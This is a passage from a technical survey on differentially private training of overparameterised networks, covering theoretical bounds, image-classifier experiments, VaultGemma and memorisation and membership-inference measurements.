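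*Dimension Independent Generalization of DP-SGD for Overparameterized Smooth Convex Optimization* (Ma, Marinov and Zhang, 2022) uses the curvature of the loss in each direction, rather than the number of directions, to measure the effect of noise. If training leaves noise of variance s² on every weight, the loss rises by about s²/2 times the trace of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), which is the sum of the curvatures in all p directions. In logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, the trace is at most 0.25, even with a billion weights, because adding weights spreads the same total curvature over more directions.

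For such problems, DP-SGD provably keeps the ordinary 1/√n rate for any ε down to about n^(−1/4), which is 0.067 for 50,000 examples. At that ε, with p equal to n, the earlier bound is 0.067 and the new one is 0.0045, ignoring constants and logarithms. The method takes about n^1.5 single-example steps, or 224 passes over a dataset of this size. The proof requires a convex loss, bounded gradients and unconstrained weights.

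These results do not cover the random-features model, even though only its last layer is trained and its loss is convex. The features span at least n directions, so the bound of Song and colleagues is about 1/ε even on generous assumptions. At ε = 1, this is no better than always outputting zero. The trace that Ma and colleagues use grows in proportion to p because each added feature adds its own curvature.

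### A model in which privacy is almost free

Bombari and Mondelli got round these obstacles by following the whole path of training. Their model is

f(x) = φ(Vx) · θ,

where x is an input with d numbers, V is a fixed random matrix with p rows, φ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry, and θ is the only part that training changes. The loss is the squared error, and the baseline is gradient descent run without privacy until it converges.

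In the version published in PNAS in 2025, *Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime* proves that, up to logarithms, the excess population risk of DP-GD is at most of order

d/(nε) + √(d/n) + √(n/d^1.5).

The number of parameters, p, does not appear in the theorem's bound. The theorem only requires p to be at least of order n², where n is the number of examples, and Bombari and Mondelli expect that p much larger than n would be enough. It also assumes that the inputs have no extreme values and vary somewhat in every direction, and that n is between d and d^1.5, where d is the input dimension. The result does not cover the rare subgroups in the long-tail argument, because this kind of data lacks them.

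The reason p cancels can be seen by following the noise.

1. Each feature has a value of about 1, so one example's gradient has length about √p. The clipping length has to be about √p too, and the noise grows with it.
2. A model with more features also learns faster. The total training time, meaning the learning rate times the number of steps, only needs to be about d/p.
3. After that time, the noise accumulated on each weight has a variance of about d²/(p·n²ε²).
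4. A prediction adds up the noise from p weights, so its variance is about d²/(n²ε²).

The remaining two terms of the bound come mostly from stopping early. Training stops before the model has fitted everything the baseline fits, but what it hasn't fitted has little effect on predictions for new data.

Privacy barely raises test error here because, with between d and d^1.5 examples, the non-private model no longer improves with more data. About d examples are enough to learn what the model can learn at this scale, essentially the part of the target that is linear in the inputs, and the rest can be used to hide individuals' data. The test error of gradient descent falls again as n approaches d², when the model starts to learn quadratic patterns. Bombari and Mondelli say it is unclear whether DP-GD would improve at the same rate there. The theorem therefore compares the private model with a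 baseline that had stopped benefiting from more data, and it does not cover the ranges where each new example still makes a large difference.

The bound is also small only for very large problems. With inputs of 10,000 numbers, 100,000 examples and ε = 1, its three terms are 0.1, 0.32 and 0.32. They total 0.74, while a model that always outputs zero has a loss of about 1. At that input size, 100,000 examples gives the smallest possible sum of the last two terms. Even with the best number of examples for each input size d, that sum shrinks only as d^(−1/8), so bringing it below 0.1 would take inputs of about 26 billion numbers.

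These figures leave out logarithmic factors, including the fifth power of log n in the first term, which is about 200,000 for 100,000 examples. The theorem shows that extra parameters need not hurt in the limit, but it gives no useful error bound for any dataset in use.

The experiments are more persuasive at ordinary sizes. On synthetic data with 100 input features, 2,000 examples and ε = 4, the test loss of ordinary gradient descent peaked where p equalled n, as in double descent. The test loss of DP-GD instead fell steadily as p grew and levelled off close to the non-private loss, which suggests that private training acts like a penalty on large weights.

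Bombari and Mondelli then trained both layers of two-layer networks with about 10,000 to 10 million parameters on 50,000 MNIST images at ε = 1. Test accuracy rose until the network had about 100,000 parameters and then stayed level. For a network with 1,000 hidden units, the difference between private and ordinary training shrank as the number of examples grew. They tuned the training settings separately for each network size. The best number of steps fell as the network grew, so keeping a small network's settings for a large one would mean training for too long and adding too much noise.

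### Image networks that improved with size

Because of the √p argument, people building private image classifiers used shallow networks or hand-designed features, or confined the updates to a few dimensions. By early 2022 the best private accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra data was 71.7%, from a nine-layer network.

De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) did much to change this in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*. They tuned the training method for privacy on Wide-ResNets, a standard type of image network. The table shows the accuracy of a 40-layer network at ε = 8 as their changes are added one at a time, measured on 5,000 images held out from the CIFAR-10 training set.

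| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DP-SGD without batch normalisation, batches of 256 | 50.8% |
| With group normalisation | 66.3% |
| With batches of 4,096 | 70.0% |
| With weight standardisation | 71.2% |
| With 16 altered copies of each picture | 78.4% |
| With averaging of the parameters | 79.7% |

Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal signals using the whole batch, which mixes the examples together, so DP-SGD can no longer clip the influence of each one. Group normalisation rescales the signals within a single image, and weight standardisation rescales the weights themselves.

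Image networks usually train on randomly cropped and flipped copies of images. Using one altered copy per image lowered accuracy in private training, apparently because it made the gradients more variable. De and colleagues averaged the gradients of 16 copies of each image before clipping, which doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee because each image still contributes only one clipped gradient. Averaging the parameters over training doesn't weaken it either, since the privacy accounting already covers every intermediate model.

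They then compared two networks on the official test set, one with 16 layers and about 2.7 million parameters and the other with 40 layers and about 9 million. The first column gives the best earlier results, which Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh obtained with hand-designed features.

| ε | Hand-designed features | 16 layers | 40 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 56.8% | 56.4% |
| 2 | 67.2% | 64.9% | 65.9% |
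| 3 | 69.3% | 69.2% | 70.7% |
| 4 | – | 71.9% | 73.5% |
| 8 | – | 79.5% | 81.4% |
| No privacy | 71% | over 94% | over 95% |

At the same σ and clipping length, the noise vector in the larger network is about 1.8 times as long. The larger network was still more accurate at every ε from 2 upwards. At ε = 1 the difference between the two networks was within the variation between repeated runs, about half a point, and the hand-designed features were more accurate than both. De and colleagues think those features did well because they need few updates. They also found that the best depth increases with ε.

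Increasing the network's size added at most two points, while the better training method added 29, so the experiment is stronger evidence that size does little harm than that it helps. The experiment varied depth but kept the width factor the same, so it does not show what happens when a network gets wider. It also does not account for the privacy loss from trying many settings on the same data.

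De and colleagues saw similar results on larger tasks. Their 50-layer network reached the 32.4% ImageNet accuracy that Ponomareva and colleagues quote, whereas an earlier 18-layer network had reached 6.9% at ε = 13.2. When they first trained a network without privacy on 4 billion labelled images and then fine-tuned it privately on ImageNet, it reached 86.7% at ε = 8 and 83.8% at ε = 0.5, compared with 88.5% when fine-tuned without privacy. Using both a larger network and a larger public dataset improved the private results, so these figures do not separate their effects.

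Progress in training from scratch has since been slower. Klause and colleagues soon combined these methods with their own normalisation technique and reached 82.5% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, from July 2026, still cites the 40-layer results as the best that DP-SGD achieves from scratch. Its own method reaches 83% at ε = 1, but protects only the images, not their labels. On ImageNet, *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) gives 39.2% as the best result from scratch at ε = 8.

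The gains have not come mainly from larger networks. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tang and colleagues beat De and colleagues' from-scratch results on CIFAR-10 with the smaller, 16-layer design, by first training it on images generated by random processes, which contain no private data. Mokhtari and colleagues also question how far results on everyday photographs carry over to sensitive data such as medical scans, and propose chest X-rays and retinal images as additional tests.

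Large private models are not always overparameterised. VaultGemma trained on nearly 13 times as many sequences as it has parameters, so even the worst-case term √p/(nε) is about one in a million, assuming βL is 1. Its success is therefore weak evidence about networks with more parameters than examples.

### When training changes every layer

The random-features theorem covers networks whose first layer is fixed, but the networks in these experiments learn all their layers. Most theory for networks that learn every layer relies on the neural tangent kernel (NTK), an approximation that treats a very wide network as almost linear in its weights near their starting values.

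Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters*, dropped clipping and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between training runs on neighbouring datasets to measure how much a network's gradients reveal about one example. Greater width always weakened their privacy guarantee because it made the gradients larger, but greater depth could strengthen it. With LeCun initialisation and a width equal to the input size, the bound on the squared gradient norm is about 50 times smaller for ten layers than for two. The more common He initialisation does not have this advantage.

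This suggests that depth may help, but the analysis differs considerably from DP-SGD. Ye and colleagues left out clipping, which would give every network the same maximum gradient length, so that they could isolate the effect of the architecture. Their error bound covers only the training loss of linearised networks.

Shen and colleagues keep clipping and bound the error on new data for fully connected networks with any number of layers. Leaving out factors for depth, the input size and logarithms, the cost of privacy in their bound is

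m²√T/(n²ε²),

where m is the width of each layer and T the number of steps. With 50,000 examples, 1,000 steps and ε = 1, this is 0.013 for a width of 1,000 and 1.3 for a width of 10,000. The bound therefore gets worse as the network grows, yet its proof requires the width to be sufficiently large for the NTK approximation to hold. It is an upper bound, so it does not show that wide networks actually do worse.

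A bound that depends on the input size instead of the number of parameters now exists for one kind of trained network. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, each connection applies its own learned curve to a number, whereas an ordinary network multiplies by a weight and applies the same fixed activation everywhere. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization, Generalization and Differential Privacy Bounds for Gradient Descent on Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, train both layers of a two-layer network of this type with DP-GD. Up to logarithms, they bound its average loss on new data over the course of training by

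√d/(γ⁴nε),

where d is the number of inputs. The margin γ measures how cleanly the network's starting gradients separate the two classes, and the proof assumes that it is above zero. Their method keeps the weights within a fixed distance of the start instead of clipping gradients.

For 50,000 MNIST-sized inputs and ε = 1, √d/(nε) is only 0.0006. But the largest margin γ measured on synthetic data was about 0.1, which makes 1/γ⁴ roughly 9,000 and the bound about 5 before including the logarithms. As with the random-features model, the formula is better at describing how error changes with the size of the problem than at predicting the error.

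The theorem also restricts the width to a range, because a network that is too narrow cannot learn and one that is too wide amplifies the noise. At the recommended training time, n, d and ε cancel out of the upper limit, leaving only the margin and logarithms. Wang and colleagues call a width of this order essentially necessary for private training. That is a strong reading, since the limit is a condition for their guarantee, and they note that nobody has proved a lower bound specific to private Kolmogorov–Arnold networks. The theorem's width of about log⁶(n/δ)/γ⁶ is also too large to use literally, since the logarithmic factor alone is over 100 million for 50,000 examples and δ = 0.00001.

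In Wang and colleagues' experiments at ε = 2, test accuracy on MNIST peaked at about 8 hidden units and then fell. On synthetic data it peaked at about 64. This seems to contradict Bombari and Mondelli, who found that accuracy stayed level up to 10 million parameters. However, the two studies used different networks and tuned them differently. Bombari and Mondelli chose new settings for each network size, while Wang and colleagues studied width and training time separately. Since larger networks need fewer steps, some of the decline may come from training the wide networks for too long.

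Another way to protect wide networks from the noise is to make it partly cancel between steps. *Optimization Risk Bounds for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks Trained by DP-SGD with Correlated Noise* (Wang, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of DP-SGD that subtracts a fraction λ of the previous step's noise from the current step's. The analysis includes clipping and random batches, but only the first layer is trained. With independent noise (λ = 0), the bound on the loss for new data is of order 1/√n + √d/(nε), again for a limited range of widths.

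One noise term in the bound on the training loss still grows in proportion to the width times the number of inputs, and so to the number of parameters. Correlated noise multiplies this term by (1 − λ)² + λ²η, where λ sets the strength of the correlation and η is the effective learning rate. With λ = 0.9 and η = 0.01, the term shrinks about 55-fold. The net reduction is smaller because correlated noise needs a larger noise multiplier to reach the same ε. For training on the full dataset, some positive λ still provably gives a better bound than independent noise at equal privacy.

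The experiments used 5,000 examples and 32 hidden units, on synthetic data and on telling handwritten 3s from 8s. Training loss fell as λ rose, but every run used the same noise multiplier, so the runs did not have equal privacy. The proofs cover only two-class problems, and extending them to ordinary fully connected or convolutional networks is still an open problem.

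## What measurements on trained networks show

Papers on private training often report test accuracy without training accuracy, so there is more evidence about test error than about the generalisation gap.

### Measured gaps in image classifiers

He, Wang and Tao (2021), in *Tighter Generalization Bounds for Iterative Privacy-Preserving Algorithms*, set out to test the link between privacy and generalisation on deep networks. They prove that if a private training method has an ε above 0.2 and enough examples, the generalisation gap in a single run exceeds 1.2(1 − 0.9e^(−ε)) only with a small probability proportional to δ. This limit is 80 points at ε = 1 and passes 100 points at an ε of about 1.7, so the bound is vacuous over most of the range it covers. They present that wide range as an improvement on an earlier theorem that stopped at 0.1.

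He and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on MNIST, and the image networks VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used ordinary SGD without clipping or privacy noise, so the experiments have no ε and can't show how the generalisation gap changes with it. They measured privacy by the success of a membership-inference attack, which guesses whether a given example was in the training set, and ran the attack after every pass over the data. The rank correlation between the attack's accuracy and the gap was between 0.80 and 1.00 in all five combinations of network and dataset. A correlation of 1 means that both quantities put the passes in exactly the same order.

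Some of the correlation between attack accuracy and the generalisation gap follows from how the attacks work. The simplest membership attack guesses "training example" whenever the network classifies the example correctly. Its accuracy is 50% plus half the gap, so a 20-point gap gives it 60% accuracy whatever the training method. Attack accuracy and the gap also both rose with training time, and measurements from successive passes of one network are not independent. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary networks overfit more the longer they train, but they don't test differential privacy.

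Private networks tend to have smaller generalisation gaps in experiments. Abadi and colleagues found this on MNIST, and in the CelebA experiments of Kulynych and colleagues, the gap for the worst-performing group widened as ε grew. Mokhtari and colleagues trained private and non-private classifiers on chest X-rays and retinal photographs. The non-private models overfitted and needed early stopping, but the researchers saw no overfitting in the private models, whose ε ranged from 1 to 8. The swapping argument can't explain this, because its upper limit on the gap rises from 46 points at ε = 1 to almost 100 at ε = 8.

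### Test accuracy from scratch

The table gives the highest test accuracies that recent papers cite for private training. The rows differ in the data used to pretrain the network.

| Dataset | Earlier training data | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 60.6% | 82.5% | over 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | synthetic images | 72.3% | 85.3% | 91.7% (clipping, no noise) |
| CIFAR-10 | real photographs | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
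| ImageNet | none | – | 39.2% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet | synthetic images | 26.5% | 39.4% | – |
| ImageNet | real photographs | 84.4% | 86.7% | 88.5% |

Some rows use different networks in different columns, so comparisons across columns are only approximate. This is also why the CIFAR-10 figure for real photographs is slightly higher at ε = 1 than at ε = 8. The table omits the method that reaches 83% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 because it protects the images but not their labels.

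The synthetic-image rows come from *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (Tang, Panda and colleagues, 2023). They first trained a network on images from an untrained image generator, which look like abstract textures and contain nobody's data. They then spent a small part of the privacy budget training only the last layer, and the rest training the whole network. The last layer has few parameters, so the noise vector added to its gradient is short, and training the whole network then starts from a classifier that already works. The synthetic images raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 12.5 points with the noise needed for ε = 1, compared with only 2.7 points without noise.

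Their ImageNet figures came from a variant that used less compute and trained only a final layer on features from a network trained on synthetic images. It reached 39.4% accuracy at ε = 8, about the same as the 39.2% from a run that used much more compute to train a whole network from scratch.

A 16-layer network reaches over 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, and the same network reaches 88.9% with clipping but no noise. Tang and colleagues attribute this loss to the bias that clipping introduces. Adding the noise for ε = 8 lowers accuracy to 79.5%, and adding the noise for ε = 1 lowers it to 56.8%, so noise causes most of the loss at strong privacy.

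Private training reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, the method with synthetic images reached 55.0% accuracy at ε = 8, compared with 71.7% with clipping alone. Ordinary DP-SGD reached 44.2% at ε = 8 and 66.7% with clipping alone.

Tang and colleagues published their noise settings, so the calculation based on those settings can also bound the average generalisation gap of their CIFAR-10 networks. Every run used batches of 4,096 from the 50,000 training images.

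| ε | Noise multiplier | Steps | Test error | Largest average gap, from the noise settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 | 875 | 27.7% | 18 points |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1,125 | 22.8% | 35 points |
| 4 | 3.8 | 1,687 | 18.1% | 64 points |
| 8 | 2.6 | 2,468 | 14.7% | no useful limit |

The generalisation gap cannot exceed the test error, so at ε = 8 the measured test error alone limits it to 14.7 points. In this table, the privacy guarantee gives a tighter limit only at ε = 1, where it implies that the network classifies at most about 90% of its training images correctly on average.

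### How far to trust the records

Private training is noisier and much slower than ordinary training, which discourages researchers from repeating runs. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) re-ran 11 techniques that had been reported to set records. Their results in the original settings were consistent with all 11 papers, but only seven techniques fully delivered the claimed improvement on other datasets or network designs. The other four tended to come from papers that had reported a single run, tested few tasks or not checked which component caused the gain. A difference of 0.2 points between two ImageNet records is therefore weak evidence that one technique is better.

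Training details also matter as much as ε. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, DP-SGD reached 71.0% test accuracy in the *DP-MicroAdam* experiments, while De and colleagues reached 79.5% with a 16-layer network of the same design. At ε = 4, the best configuration tried in *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor, 2026) reached 50.3%, while the 16-layer network of De and colleagues reached 71.9%. Because test accuracy can differ by more than 20 points at the same ε, any comparison meant to show the effect of the privacy level on test error has to hold the rest of the training method fixed.

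### What public pretraining changes

Pretraining on real photographs without privacy closes most of the gap in test accuracy between private and non-private training. On ImageNet, DeepMind (2022) compared its private accuracy of 86.7% with a non-private record of 91%. The same network reached 88.5% when De and colleagues fine-tuned it without privacy, so privacy itself lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

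Larger pretrained networks also lose less accuracy under private training. *DP-MicroAdam* fine-tuned three sizes of the same image network, pretrained on ImageNet, at ε = 8.

| Network | CIFAR-10, private | CIFAR-10, non-private | CIFAR-100, private | CIFAR-100, non-private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 92.5% | 97.2% | 71.7% | 84.9% |
| DeiT-Small | 96.2% | 98.1% | 78.8% | 88.2% |
| DeiT-Base | 97.1% | 98.5% | 83.6% | 90.5% |

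The largest private network is heavily overparameterised, with far more parameters than training images, and has a low CIFAR-10 test error of 2.9%. Its generalisation gap is therefore at most 2.9 points, though its test error is still about twice that of the non-private version.

However, the privacy guarantee covers only the data used for private fine-tuning. It compares two versions of that dataset while the pretraining data stay the same, so it does not protect a person whose photograph was in the pretraining set. *VaultGemma*, the report on Google's private language model, warns that a model may memorise personal information during pretraining and that private fine-tuning does not erase it. If the developers publish the model's weights, anyone can search them for this information, and calling the model "private" gives a false sense of security.

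The guarantee on the generalisation gap narrows in the same way. It limits the difference between the model's error on the private training set and its error on new data from the same source, but not how far the model overfitted its pretraining data.

Public pretraining also makes it hard to tell what the private training contributed. CLIP models learn from captioned images on the internet and can classify pictures given only the class names. Mokhtari and colleagues report that one such model scored 99.75% on CIFAR-10 before training on any CIFAR-10 pictures. Because its output doesn't depend on the private data, its ε and its expected gap are both zero, and its low test error comes entirely from the public data. Mokhtari and colleagues recommend tracking such results alongside private ones, because otherwise a record set with private training could be worse than the result the same public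 data give without it.

Private medical data are a harder test. Mokhtari and colleagues scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50%. Without training on these images, the same CLIP model scored 59.1% on the chest X-rays and 50.7% on the retinal photographs. The next table gives scores for the retinal task, which has 35,126 training images.

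| Model | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet from scratch | 55.5% | 57.7% | 62.0% |
| Small network on hand-designed features | 63.7% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| Wide-ResNet, pretrained on ImageNet | 69.3% | 80.8% | 83.6% |

With hand-designed features, the private model at ε = 8 is within 2 points of its non-private version. But the best published non-private model, which was also pretrained on ImageNet, reaches 95.1%, so a small gap between the two versions can mean that the non-private baseline is weak. The private model trained from scratch does little better than guessing at ε = 1.

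### A language model trained privately from the start

VaultGemma avoids the problem of unprotected pretraining data because its developers used DP-SGD throughout pretraining. When it was released in 2025, it was the largest language model with published weights trained this way. Its guarantee of ε ≤ 2 applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The table compares it with the non-private Gemma 3 of the same size and with the largest GPT-2.

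| Benchmark | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA (questions about social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | – |
| TriviaQA (factual questions, five examples given) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

VaultGemma's developers say it is about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. They give scores for both VaultGemma and GPT-2 on six benchmarks, and each model was ahead on three. VaultGemma's largest relative loss against Gemma 3 was on TriviaQA, where a model has to produce a fact itself instead of choosing from a list. That fits Ramesh and colleagues' finding that privately trained models get more facts wrong.

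The comparison with Gemma 3 doesn't isolate the effect of privacy. VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data mixture and older training recipe, and its developers used shorter sequences than usual so that they could use larger batches. Some of the 19-point difference on ARC-Easy may come from these choices. A non-private model with the same design, trained on the same data for the same number of steps, would give a better estimate of the effect of privacy.

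### The memorisation test

The developers also tested whether VaultGemma would reproduce its training text. They sampled about a million texts from its training corpora, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and compared its continuation with the next 50 tokens of the original. They counted a text as exactly memorised if all 50 tokens matched, and as approximately memorised if changing at most 10% of the continuation would turn it into the original.

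VaultGemma's developers tested it for two kinds of memorisation and detected neither. They detected some memorisation in every non-private Gemma model they tested, at lower rates in newer models, which they attributed to changes in design and training. VaultGemma used the older recipe, so those changes can't explain its result.

If the samples are representative, zero matches in a million means that the true rate is below about 3 in a million with 95% confidence. Up to about 38,000 of the 12.7 billion training sequences could therefore still be memorised. The test also detects only text that the model would produce after the right 50 tokens, so it would miss a passage that the model had become slightly more confident about but couldn't recite.

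The test doesn't measure the generalisation gap either. A non-private model that reproduces a tiny share of its training text verbatim can have almost the same average loss on training text and new text, because those passages hardly affect the average.

### Whether language-model pretraining is overparameterised

VaultGemma was trained on 13 trillion tokens, or 13,000 tokens and nearly 13 sequences per parameter, so it isn't overparameterised by either count. By contrast, the CIFAR-10 image classifier of Zhang and colleagues holds 52.8 million bits, more than 300 times the roughly 166,000 needed to write down the labels of all 50,000 pictures. VaultGemma's parameters hold 32 billion bits at 32 bits each. If each token carried just one bit of unpredictable information, the training text would need 13 trillion bits, about 400 times as many.

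The same calculation gives an upper bound on how much memorisation could lower the average training loss. If VaultGemma used every bit of its parameters to store training text, its loss would fall by about 0.0025 bits per token. Real models need most of their capacity for grammar and facts, so the reduction would be smaller.

Whether larger models are overparameterised depends on what counts as an example. Gemma 2 27B, a non-private model trained on the same 13 trillion tokens, has about 480 training tokens per parameter. But if the text is cut into sequences of 1,024 tokens, the model has more than twice as many parameters as sequences. Even so, it couldn't fit its training text exactly, and the ability to do that is what makes overparameterised networks puzzling.

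Ordinary pretraining is also unlikely to produce a large gap between training and test loss, because models typically see each text only once or a few times. During the first pass, every batch is new to the model, so its loss on a batch before the update measures its loss on unseen text. The two losses start to separate only when text repeats. *VaultGemma* doesn't report training and held-out losses for its non-private relatives, and their memorisation rates are the only direct sign that they treat some training text differently.

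VaultGemma's noise settings guarantee an average generalisation gap of at most about 3 points, but a non-private model trained on the same data would probably have had a small gap too, so privacy had little room to narrow it. VaultGemma is strong evidence that private training suppresses memorisation of individual texts and lowers accuracy at this scale. Fine-tuning a large pretrained model on a small private dataset comes closer to the overparameterised setting.

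### Small gaps from underfitting

Measured generalisation gaps are hard to interpret because a network that has barely learned its training data will have a small gap with or without privacy. Shanmugam and colleagues compared the lengths of the clipped gradient and the added noise in a 16-layer network during its first pass over CIFAR-10 at ε = 4. With batches of 256, the noise was about 17 times as long as the gradient. With batches of 4,096, the gradient was 1.75 times as long as the noise. On CIFAR-100, where gradients are weaker, the gradient was only a fifth as long as the noise even with the larger batches. In these conditions a network can learn patterns that many images share, but it has little chance of fitting every training image.

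If underfitting is the main problem, a method that recovers more of the signal from the noisy gradients should raise test accuracy without weakening privacy. *DiSK* (2024) does this with a Kalman filter, which estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements, here by combining each noisy gradient with estimates from earlier steps. With ε = 8 or less, it raised the accuracy of networks trained from scratch from 63% to 75% on CIFAR-10, from 21% to 42% on CIFAR-100 and from 33.6% to 36.9% on ImageNet. Test error fell by as much as 21 points with no change in the limit that ε places on the generalisation gap. Test error in these networks therefore depends mainly on how well they fit the training data, and the gap is a minor part of it.

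The best way to separate the effects of privacy and underfitting would be to train an ordinary network and stop when its training accuracy matches the private network's. If the private network then had higher test accuracy, clipping and noise would have an effect beyond slowing down learning. The main results of the studies above don't include this comparison.

Some findings bear on the question indirectly. In He and colleagues' experiments, the generalisation gap of the non-private networks grew with training time, so stopping training early would also have given a small gap. In the CelebA experiments, shorter training and weight decay narrowed the gap for the worst-performing group without any privacy. Tang and colleagues' runs with clipping but no noise come closest to a very weakly private network. These runs reach much higher test accuracy than the runs at ε = 8, but the tables don't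 include the training accuracies needed to calculate how the gap changed.

Ordinary regularisation can also produce small generalisation gaps in networks that fit well. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 without differential privacy and varied the regularisation. When the training images were only flipped and cropped, the test loss was over 700 times the training loss, and a strong membership inference attack identified 8.5% of the training images at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With more varied augmentation, 10% dropout and weight decay, the attack identified only 1.2%. That network's test accuracy was 93.2%, so the gap between its training and test accuracy was at most 6.8 percentage points.

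Its test error is less than half that of the best private network trained from scratch in the table above. But the attack still correctly identifies training images 12 times as often as it misidentifies other images as training images, and with a negligible δ, a private model would need an ε of at least 2.5 to allow that ratio.
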